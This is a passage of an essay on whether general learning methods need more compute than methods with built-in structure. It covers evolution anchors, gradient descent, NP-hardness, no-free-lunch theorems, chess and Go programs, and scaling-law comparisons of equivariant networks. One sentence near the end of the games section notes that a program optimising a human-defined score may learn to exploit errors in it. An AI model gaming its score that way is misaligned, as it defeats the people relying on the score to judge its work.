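A selection effect could also make evolution's computation an underestimate of what search would need. Suppose that human-level intelligence arises on only one in a million Earth-like planets. Repeating evolution from the start would then take about a million attempts on average, at 10⁴¹ operations each. But observers looking back at their own planet's history would see only one successful attempt, because no observers evolve on the planets where it failed. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate that this effect could add up to six orders of magnitude to Cotra's figure.

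Shulman and Bostrom consider a much more extreme possibility, in which intelligence arises on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. They find that our existence is evidence against this hypothesis under some theories of evidence but not others. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every evolved intelligent being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so on this view our existence is not evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve.

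Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers, and that factor outweighs almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little biological evidence.

Intelligence in other lineages is evidence that avoids this problem, because our existence only requires intelligence to have evolved in our own line of ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became highly intelligent long after their ancestors had separated from ours. The route from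 a worm to a tool-using animal therefore probably did not depend on an extraordinary fluke.

This evidence can't show that neurons were easy to evolve, because all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, and the methods an octopus's brain uses may not extend to that level. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, under the self-sampling assumption, the record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, although it rules out many particular ways that could be true.

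Training runs don't suffer from this selection effect, because researchers would still exist to record a failure. They are better evidence of how hard it is to find intelligent programs by gradient descent, though a model that learns from human writing also draws on what evolution has already achieved.

### A direction for every weight

Of the routes that Cotra considers, repeating evolution takes the most computation and matching the learning in a single human life takes the least. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations, fewer than the largest training runs. Cotra didn't expect engineers to match the brain's efficiency at once, so her median for this route is about 1,000 times higher. Her other anchors lie between the lifetime and evolution figures. The gap between 10²⁴ for a lifetime and 10⁴¹ for evolution, 17 orders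 of magnitude, shows roughly how much the outcome of this dispute matters. Human-level ability is far out of reach if a learner has to rediscover everything that evolution discovered, by evolution's methods, but current computing power may already be enough if engineers can supply what evolution put into the infant brain or relearn it with little computation.

Gradient descent needs less computation than evolution because it gets more information from each trial. A mutation is a change in a random direction, and its effect shows only afterwards, in how well the creature carrying it does. Gradient descent computes the slope for every weight before it takes a step. For GPT-3's 175 billion weights, finding those slopes by Minsky's method of testing one input at a time would take 175 billion runs, while using calculus takes about three times the computation of a single run.

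OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in batches of about 3.2 million, so it adjusted the weights only about 100,000 times. A blind search that tried that many candidates would cover programs about 17 bits long, roughly the length of two letters of text.

The comparison slightly favors gradient descent, because each adjustment used millions of tokens, whereas a blind search might reject a candidate almost immediately. Gradient descent also started with an architecture and a learning rule that people had designed, while evolution had to produce both. But these differences are tiny compared with the number of possible settings of 175 billion weights.

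Following a direction of improvement helps only if it leads to a good solution. Minsky worried that a hill-climbing search would stop at a minor peak or wander on flat ground. Large networks mostly avoid minor peaks, and a common explanation is that they have so many weights. A point is a peak only if no combination of small changes improves it, which seems to be rare with billions of possible directions. Flat ground remains a problem on some tasks. Text prediction avoids it because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a slight improvement in its predictions slightly lowers the error.

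If an agent receives one reward at the end of a long task and nearly always fails, it has almost no information for calculating a direction of improvement. Reinforcement learning has to estimate that direction from many attempts, so it again needs a large amount of computation for trial and error, unless something such as pretraining has already made success reasonably common.

### What NP-hardness rules out

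Baum argued against writing the program of the mind by hand, partly on the premise that finding compact programs is NP-hard. If that were a practical barrier, it would hinder a machine learning the program as much as a person writing it. The theorems behind the premise concern a precise task, such as finding, for any set of examples, even the hardest, the smallest program of a given kind that fits them exactly.

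Neural networks show that NP-hardness need not be a practical barrier to learning. In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three simple neurons can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights.

People who train neural networks don't contradict the theorem that training is NP-hard, because the problem they solve is different from the one in the theorem. Their examples come from photographs or text, not from an opponent who chose them to be as difficult as possible. They accept a network that makes some errors, and they use networks far larger than the smallest that would do the job, which leaves many good settings to find instead of a few. Other NP-hard problems are similar in practice. Researchers have found the exact shortest route through a set of 85,900 points,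 and approximate methods often come within a few per cent of the shortest route on much larger maps.

In an email exchange, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore told Baum that a claim about NP-hardness requires a formal statement of the problem, and that the assumptions that make the mathematics possible are the ones in dispute. He argued that theorists had defined generalisation narrowly enough to prove theorems about it, so their results implied nothing about the richer process in human minds. Baum replied that he had never claimed a proof. He granted that an NP-hard problem might be easy on average or in a particular case, but said that anyone who doubted such problems were really hard shouldn't use cryptography. Every learning problem rich enough to be interesting had turned out to be NP-hard, he argued, so it was sensible to bet that thought would be too.

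Loosemore was right that the theorems don't transfer automatically. Still, Baum's remark about cryptography shows that some search problems are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. But cryptographers design those problems so that a nearly correct key is no more useful than a completely wrong one, and there is no reason to expect patterns in the natural world to be hidden in this way.

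Gradient descent can still fail on a simple pattern. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of 50 particular switches are up, and those 50 are hidden in a row of 100. School algebra can recover the rule from a little over 100 examples. But a guess that includes only 49 of the right switches predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss. Small improvements to the guess don't reduce the error, so the error gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust it. The problem is easy for a method designed to look for this kind of rule, so NP-hardness doesn't explain the failure.

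The NP-hardness premise therefore doesn't show that general learning needs infeasible compute. Whether general learning needs that much depends on how closely the abilities that make up human intelligence resemble the hidden switches, and how far they can be learned in small steps that each reduce the error.

Baum would still have reason to object to using an oversized network, which is one way around the theorem. Such a network is not compact, so it has room to memorise its examples, and he had asked what would force an automatic method to generalise instead.

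### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to make that question unanswerable for any general method. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They considered a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and search methods that never test the same candidate twice. For any two such methods, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and any number of tests *m*,

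Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂).

Here *d* is the list of scores a method has obtained after *m* tests, *f* is a function that assigns a score to every candidate, and the sum runs over all such functions. This means that if every way of assigning scores is equally likely, all methods have the same chance of getting any given list of scores.

For example, if three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. The first candidate a method tries scores 1 in four of them, whichever candidate it is, and the next scores 1 in two of those four. The first result doesn't help predict the second, so no strategy for choosing the next candidate can help. On average over all functions, hill climbing does no better than a method that always moves to the worst neighbour.

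The theorem rules out a learner that needs no assumptions. It doesn't show that each task needs its own hand-made assumptions, because it gives every function equal weight, and nearly all functions are patternless. With 1,000 candidates and two possible scores, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ of them can be described in under 900 bits. Newell and Simon had already said that no solver can search intelligently when solutions are scattered at random, as they are in almost all the functions the theorem averages over.

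Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*. They argue that real data are far simpler than data drawn uniformly at random, and that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models tend to generate simple sequences even when their weights are random. The single assumption that simple patterns are more likely can therefore help with many tasks. The networks' bias towards simplicity also suggests an answer to Baum's question, since a network with room to memorise may still learn a simpler rule.

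But a preference for simplicity isn't enough to make learning feasible. Universal search prefers short programs more strictly than any neural network does, yet it needs far too much computation to be practical. A practical learner needs both a suitable preference and a way to find the solutions it prefers with a manageable amount of computation. Goldblum and colleagues offer good evidence that networks have a suitable preference on a range of tasks, but whether gradient descent can find programs as capable as a human mind is a separate question.

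### Random changes to a trained network

Recent experiments appear to show that gradients matter less than all this suggests. An evolution strategy makes several copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, scores the copies on a task, and moves the original towards the noise that scored best. It never calculates a gradient. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to improve pretrained language models with billions of weights, with only about 30 copies at each step. On an arithmetic puzzle, the method did better than standard reinforcement learning.

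If the network were an arbitrary point in the space of possible weights, thirty copies should be far too few. In a space with seven billion dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and thirty random directions together capture, on average, about four billionths of the gradient's squared length. A method that works with so little information must be starting from an unusual point, where many different changes lead to improvement.

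Gan and Isola (2026) describe such a region in *Neural Thickets*. They added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and looked for versions that did better on particular tasks. These were extremely rare around small models but common around large, well-trained ones. For the large models, they generated many random variants, kept the best few and had them vote on each answer, and this was competitive with standard methods of further training.

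The random changes work because gradient descent has already done the part of the search that takes the most computation. Pretraining adjusted the weights using trillions of tokens of mostly human writing, and left them close to other settings that give the model useful skills. In Bennett and Dietterich's terms, the generator already contains so much knowledge that even random choices from it are often good. Improvements are rare around small models, which also suggests that the same procedure would make no progress from random weights with any feasible amount of computation.

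## What chess and Go show about search and game knowledge

Chess and Go programs let researchers measure how far knowledge can replace search. Such a program looks ahead through possible moves and uses knowledge of the game to judge the positions it reaches. Researchers can change either part and count how many games the program wins. The table covers five programs, from IBM's Deep Blue to DeepMind's MuZero. Over two decades, designers replaced more and more hand-coded knowledge with learned knowledge, but all five programs still searched.

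| Program | What people built in | What it learned | What it searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Rules of chess, about 8,000 evaluation features, opening book, endgame tables | Very little | About 200 million positions a second |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules of Go, some hand-made features, convolution, tree search | Good moves and likely winners, from human games and then from playing itself | Positions generated by the rules |
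| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules and symmetries of Go, convolution, tree search | The same, from playing itself only | Positions generated by the rules |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules of each game, convolution, tree search | The same, for chess, shogi and Go | 60,000 to 80,000 chess positions a second |
| MuZero (2019) | Board layout, convolution, tree search, legal moves in the current position | The same, plus the effects of each move | Its own predictions of what would follow |

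### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo Zero

Deep Blue, often remembered as a triumph of brute force, relied on chess knowledge as well as the speed of its 480 special-purpose chess chips. In slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, its designers ranked the speed of a chip below how much they could fit on it. They aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books and to add terms for each known weakness of computer players. Grandmasters also prepared Deep Blue's opening moves, and stored tables gave it perfect play in endings with five or fewer pieces. Deep Blue's victory therefore doesn't show how much speed would have achieved without the chess knowledge.

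In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. Go has no comparable shortcut, because whether a group of stones survives may depend on what happens many moves later. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn the game knowledge themselves.

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from a database of human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. DeepMind reported that training this way took only a few hours longer than training on human expert games and produced a much stronger player. Human games saved a little training time, but the program didn't need them to play well. This is one of the cases behind Sutton's bitter lesson.

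AlphaGo Zero still exploited the symmetry of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position, so each position provided eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which did not exploit symmetry and used almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game.

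### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to run a series of simulations. Each simulation follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this new position, and the search updates the average value of every move that led there.

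At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest score on a formula of roughly this form:

*Q* + 1.25 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average value so far, from 0 to 1, and *P* is the probability the network gave it. *N* counts the simulations that have passed through the position, and *n* counts those that chose this move. Suppose that after 100 simulations, move A has an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits. It scores 0.65. Move B has an average value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.2, but only three visits, so it scores 1.13 and gets the next simulation. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A.

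During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move and plays both sides of the game. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but 400 of the 800 simulations chose it. Training then adjusts the network's probability towards 50%. It also adjusts the estimated result of each position towards the actual result of the game. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, gradient descent reduces

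(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where *z* is the actual result, *v* the network's estimate, *p* the probability it gave each move and *π* the share of simulations that chose the move.

A search that uses the network generally plays better than the network alone, so the network improves by training to match the search's choices. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. At first the network's evaluations are uninformative, and the only reliable information comes from the ends of games, where the rules determine the winner. Training on these results gradually teaches the network to evaluate earlier positions.

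By playing against itself, AlphaZero also avoids the shortage of feedback that an agent faces when it nearly always fails. Its opponent is exactly as strong as it is, so every game that isn't a draw has a winning side to learn from.

### What the matches measured

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four. It generated the games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips, each of which could perform at most 92 trillion operations a second, so generating the games took at most about 1.5 × 10²² operations. The largest published estimate for a training run is more than 30,000 times that.

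In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. The fixed time may have handicapped Stockfish, but DeepMind then held a longer match with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that the program won 155 games, drew 839 and lost six. It scored 57% of the available points, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 points on the Elo scale used to rate human chess players. On that scale, a 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64% and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

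In that match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a report on Chess.com, adds that AlphaZero stayed ahead even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it was examining 10,000 times fewer positions. Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time.

AlphaZero searched far less than Stockfish but probably used more computation. Judging by its dimensions, AlphaZero's network took about three billion operations to evaluate one chess position, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores, which could probably do no more than about 10¹² operations a second running such a program. In the same thinking time, AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions but did perhaps a hundred times more arithmetic. Its learned knowledge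 let it extract far more information from each position, and specialised chips made the extra arithmetic practical.

### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) directly measured the tradeoff between training and search using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make it harder in small steps.

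Jones wrote a fast version of AlphaZero and trained about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied their width, depth and length of training, and saved copies along the way. These copies played about 700 million games against one another. The best also played MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of this size, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A network with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to its compute, and the highest number wins. He thought this might be a coincidence.

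Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's token, which multiplies the number of possible arrangements by about 129 million. Compute grew far more slowly than that, so the network evidently learned patterns that apply to enormous numbers of positions. But the growth in compute was still exponential. Perfect play on 9×9 took just under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the pattern continued up to 19×19, it would take nearly 100,000 years on the same card.

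Jones then varied how much the trained networks searched during play. On the 9×9 board, a network trained ten times as much could reach the same strength with about 15 times less search, for example by searching ten positions per move instead of 150. This surprised him, because he had expected that gaining strength through search during play would take much less compute than gaining it through training. He explained that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. The extra training is worthwhile if the program will play often enough, since training happens once and search happens at every move.

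These exact rates may not carry over to harder games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaZero also improved predictably with compute in two other simple games, Connect Four and Pentago, but at a different rate than in Jones's data.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tried to train a chess network to play well without search. They took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. To play, a network rates each legal move and chooses the highest-rated one.

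The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorisation can't explain this result.

Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that people often resign lost positions while programs play on. They also warned that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. A tournament among the programs gives a better idea of what search adds.

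| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepMind's transformer | 2,299 | (not tested) |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | (not tested) | 2,711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | (not tested) | 2,935 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. When the two programs searched in the tournament, they used 400 simulations per move. For play without search, the table gives the result from the better of two methods. Searching added 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. A network can therefore play very well without search, but even a modest search makes it much stronger.

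DeepMind's transformer also depended heavily on search done before training. Stockfish searched for 0.05 seconds to produce each of its 15.3 billion estimates, which adds up to about 24 years of computing time. The network learned to predict the results of those searches. This moved the search from playing time to training time, as Jones's networks did. Ruoss and colleagues thought that a network trained this way was unlikely to do much better than the program that supplied its labels.

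The transformer sometimes relied on Stockfish even during play. In an overwhelmingly winning position, many moves look equally good, so a program that evaluates each position separately may play aimlessly and fail to win. When the network gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check them. If Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. They also added a check for the rule that a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times.

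Larger networks played better, but with diminishing gains. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, and doubling the size from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether still larger networks would catch up with Stockfish or whether that would require a better design. They noted that Leela's developers had built a transformer of similar size that played better with less computation because it was adapted to chess.

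### What Stockfish took from neural networks

The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero scored positions with hand-made features such as king safety and pawn structure. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for this, and they later removed the hand-written evaluation altogether.

The network came from computer shogi, where Yu Nasu had designed it to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Its input records which piece stands on which square. A typical move changes only a few of these entries, so the program can adjust the first layer's previous result instead of recalculating it from scratch. This lets Stockfish keep examining huge numbers of positions.

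In 2017, Silver and colleagues wrote that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had so far been unable to compete with programs using faster, hand-written evaluations. They suggested that AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search might suit networks better because it averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out, while alpha-beta search can carry a single large error back to the choice of move. Stockfish's later success shows that a fast enough network can work well with alpha-beta search.

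Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest for chess programs, in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish then won every season through 2024. That year, Ruoss and colleagues called Stockfish 16 the strongest chess engine, but their tournament does not settle how the two programs compare, because they limited Leela to 400 simulations a move.

Both leading chess programs combine general methods with chess-specific ones. Stockfish uses a learned evaluation and a search full of hand-written rules about which moves to skip or examine more deeply, while Leela uses a general search and a network adapted to chess. In both, learning has replaced people's judgement of what makes a position good. Stockfish's first networks still benefited from human chess knowledge, because they learned from the evaluations of an earlier, hand-written version. People now mainly decide how the program searches and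 how to make the network efficient.

### Marcus's objection and MuZero

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. Marcus disputed this in the 2018 paper that lists the abilities he wants machines to start with. He treats a system's abilities as the product of four things:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for a system's built-in algorithms, *r* for its built-in representations, *k* for its built-in knowledge and *e* for its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind's board-game programs started with tree search, convolution, the layout of the board and the rules, and learned none of these by playing. Marcus also pointed out that many members of the DeepMind team knew Go very well, including a former European champion.

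Marcus compared the Go programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels and the score. That system had no built-in rules, tree search or game-specific representations. Marcus suspected that it would fail at Go, and concluded that the Go programs owed part of their strength to their extra structure. He also expected that a single system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either existing system had.

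*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed the game's rules from the search. AlphaZero had used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero instead learns a model that takes its current internal state and a possible move, then predicts the next state, the reward, the likely winner and the best reply. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the actual board, because its predictions only have to help MuZero choose a move.

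MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of a human tester. Marcus's prediction was wrong, since one method handled both board games and Atari games with less built-in structure than AlphaZero had.

The researchers still supplied some structure. They gave MuZero the legal moves for the current position, but not for the future positions in its search. In chess, they gave it the last 100 board positions, up from eight in AlphaZero, so that it could predict draws correctly. They also used more simulations for board games than for Atari.

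The program also kept tree search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced it with a standard learning method in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This supports Marcus's claim that the right built-in algorithm makes a large difference.

Tree search is less clearly evidence against general methods. Like alpha-beta, it is a weak method, and Sutton includes search among the general methods he favours. Marcus counts it as innate structure because the system didn't learn it. So he and Sutton can agree on what AlphaZero contains and still draw opposite lessons from it. The evidence about knowledge of particular games is clearer, because DeepMind removed nearly all such knowledge without its programs playing any worse.

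### Why games are a favourable case

Marcus's other objection is harder to answer. A small amount of built-in structure that is enough for one category of tasks may be too little for another. Chess, shogi and Go all have two players, no hidden information and no element of chance. Marcus contrasted them with Diplomacy, in which players have to form alliances, and charades, which requires acting and understanding other people.

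Exact rules also let a program gain experience very quickly. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess during training, at roughly 1,400 a second. The same number of hour-long tasks in the real world, done one after another, would take about 5,000 years. Language models avoid this difficulty by learning from text that people have already written. An agent that learns only by acting needs either a simulator or a way to learn from far fewer attempts.

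MuZero shows that a program can learn to play well without being given the rules, but it still relied on experience that was easy to generate. Its record-setting Atari run used 20 billion frames, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to reuse its experience needed only 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and still reached a median of more than seven times the human score. Even in that version, the games could restart instantly after every failure.

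MuZero's learned model was less reliable outside board games. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched up to a hundred times longer than in training, and it did as well as a program with perfect knowledge of the rules. In Atari, searching longer helped only slightly, and the benefit stopped at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought the model's predictions were probably less accurate there. Searching further ahead helps little when the predictions are wrong, and most real situations are harder to predict than an Atari game.

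Finally, the rules gave AlphaZero a perfect, automatic test of success, which few tasks outside games have. Where people have to define the score themselves, a program that optimises it may learn to exploit errors in it. The results from chess and Go are strong evidence that general learning can discover domain structure when practice and verification are easy, but much weaker evidence about tasks where people would first have to build the simulator or define the score.

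## Does built-in structure lose its advantage as scale grows?

DeepMind removed nearly all knowledge of particular games from its programs without making them play worse, but those programs could play almost unlimited practice games. In most fields data and computation are scarcer, so a general method may never reach the scale at which it would overtake one with more built-in structure. That crossover point depends on how quickly each method improves as scale grows.

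### Where two error curves cross

Suppose that a method's error falls with training compute *C* as *a* × *C*^(−*b*), so that a larger exponent *b* means faster improvement. If *g* stands for the general method and *s* for the structured one, their errors are equal at

C* = (a_g / a_s)^(1/(b_g − b_s))

Here *C* is compute measured in multiples of a small reference run, so *a* is the error at that run. Suppose the general method starts with twice the error of the structured one. If its exponent is 0.10 and the structured method's is 0.05, it catches up at 2²⁰, or about 10⁶, reference runs. If its exponent is only 0.06, it catches up at 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At 10¹⁸ operations per reference run, the first case requires 10²⁴ operations, which is 1/500 of the largest published estimate for a training run. The second requires 10⁴⁸, ten million times Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution.

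With equal exponents, the curves never cross, and the general method's error stays twice as high at every scale. If both exponents are 0.05, for example, the general method always needs about a million times as much compute to match the structured method. If the structured method has the larger exponent, its lead keeps growing.

The formula leaves out any error that remains however much compute a method uses, which matters when the built-in assumption is only roughly true. A speech recogniser that assumes a fixed list of sounds will make errors on speakers who don't fit the list, and more compute won't fix them. Its error rate eventually levels off, so a general method overtakes it sooner. An assumption that is exactly true doesn't cause this kind of error, so there is less reason to expect it to become a handicap.

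To measure the two curves fairly, researchers would have to give both methods the same data and compute, tune both equally well, and repeat the comparison at scales spanning several powers of ten. Few comparisons cited in this debate meet all these conditions.

### Speech and images

Speech recognition was one of Sutton's examples. In the 1970s most teams in a US defence research programme built knowledge of phonetics, words and grammar into their systems. During the 1980s statistical systems took over, mostly using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. Around 2010 several groups greatly reduced errors by using deep networks to match sounds to states. Later systems learned to convert sound to text without a list of phonemes.

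This history is good evidence that hand-built phonetics lost, but it doesn't show how the performance of either approach changes with scale, because faster computers, more recordings and better methods arrived together. Many recognisers also still use some built-in structure, converting sound to a frequency scale modelled on human hearing before passing it to the network.

Computer vision researchers have compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, which is usually true of photographs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives the QR code as an exception, because it is full of sharp transitions and knowing one square is little help in predicting the next. A vision transformer has weaker built-in assumptions, since it cuts the image into patches and learns which ones should exchange information,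 however far apart they are.

The Google researchers who introduced the vision transformer in 2020 found that it did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, and better when trained on about 300 million. But in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on a similarly large collection, with about as much compute as the best vision transformers had used, and matched their accuracy, so the convolutional networks in the earlier comparison had apparently not reached their limit.

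Convolution therefore helps when data are scarce but seems neither to help nor to hurt much when data are plentiful. Vision transformers did not bear out Brooks's prediction that training without convolution would take vastly more resources. But they don't fully test his claim, because they apply the same weights to every patch and so keep part of convolution's built-in structure.

### A lead that stayed about the same

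Physical symmetry is an assumption that can be exactly true. When a molecule is rotated, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network's predictions follow this rule by design, whatever its weights are. A plain network has to learn the rule from examples, and engineers can help by adding randomly rotated copies of the data (data augmentation).

With enough examples, a plain network can learn the symmetry from data, so building it in may offer no advantage at scale. But the advantage may also persist, because an equivariant network never has to rule out functions that violate the symmetry and can use all its training on the rest of the problem.

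Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this on simulated collisions between solid objects. Each network predicted the next positions of three to ten objects from their positions at two earlier moments. They compared a standard transformer with one they had redesigned to respect rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Both had the same practically unlimited data and compute budgets, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and were tested at several model sizes for each budget.

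The fitted errors, with *C* in operations, were

plain: 1.03 / *C*^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / *C*^0.236

By these formulas, the plain network's error was 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest compute budget and 1.8 times at the largest. In the middle of the range, at 10¹⁸ operations, the plain network would have needed about 12 times as much compute to match the equivariant one.

With these numbers, the crossover formula predicts that the plain network catches up at about 10²⁷ operations, roughly twice as many as in the largest published training run. This estimate is very uncertain because the 95% ranges for the two exponents are 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, so the experiments are equally compatible with curves that never cross. The calculation also extends the fit across eight powers of ten, and Brehmer and colleagues made no claims beyond the range they tested.

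They measured compute in nominal operations, which makes the comparison independent of hardware but leaves out how quickly a machine can perform them. Two models with the same nominal count could differ up to tenfold in training time, and the equivariant one used its graphics processors less efficiently. A gap of that size would cancel most of a twelvefold saving. Whether it persists depends on how much engineers can improve the software for equivariant models, as they have already done for ordinary transformers.

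In a separate experiment, the researchers fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct examples. The equivariant network did far better than the plain one when data was scarce. But the plain network did just as well when it trained for thousands of passes on a small dataset with random rotations and shifts applied to the examples. This supports Sutton's view that a network can learn a symmetry by itself, although people still had to know which symmetry to use when augmenting the data.

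Even the plain network had a good deal of built-in structure. Both networks ignored the order in which the objects' surfaces were listed, and half of their attention heads attended only within a single object. Both also moved each object as a rigid whole, which substantially improved results in early trials. The experiment therefore measured the value of adding one assumption to several others.

### A lead that grew

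Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much stronger effect in chemistry. A neural force field predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, replacing a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network for one pass through the same 34 million molecules. All four pass messages between nearby atoms, but they differ in how much geometry is built in.

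| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent *b* | Fall in error with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Plain message-passing network | None | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

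Structure changes the scaling exponent here as well as the starting point. According to the fitted curves, eSEN drew level with the plain network at about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, a tiny amount of compute, and its relative lead then grew by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute. It also overtook GemNet-OC at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The network with the most elaborate geometry started behind and moved ahead as compute grew, which is the opposite of what Sutton's essay would lead one to expect.

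The comparison held the data equal, and the curves show the lowest error at each level of compute. Equivariant networks often use graphics processors inefficiently, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical hardware. The more symmetric networks still improved faster. For these four networks, this resolves the remaining doubt about the collision experiment.

Two attempts to teach the plain network the symmetry did not change its exponent. The first added a penalty for predictions that failed to rotate correctly. Calculating it meant processing five rotated copies of every molecule, which multiplied the compute by six and moved the curve to the right without making it steeper. The second applied random rotations while training on 1% of the data for 100 passes. The rotations kept the network from memorising the examples and restored its original rate of improvement, but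 eSEN's lead continued to grow.

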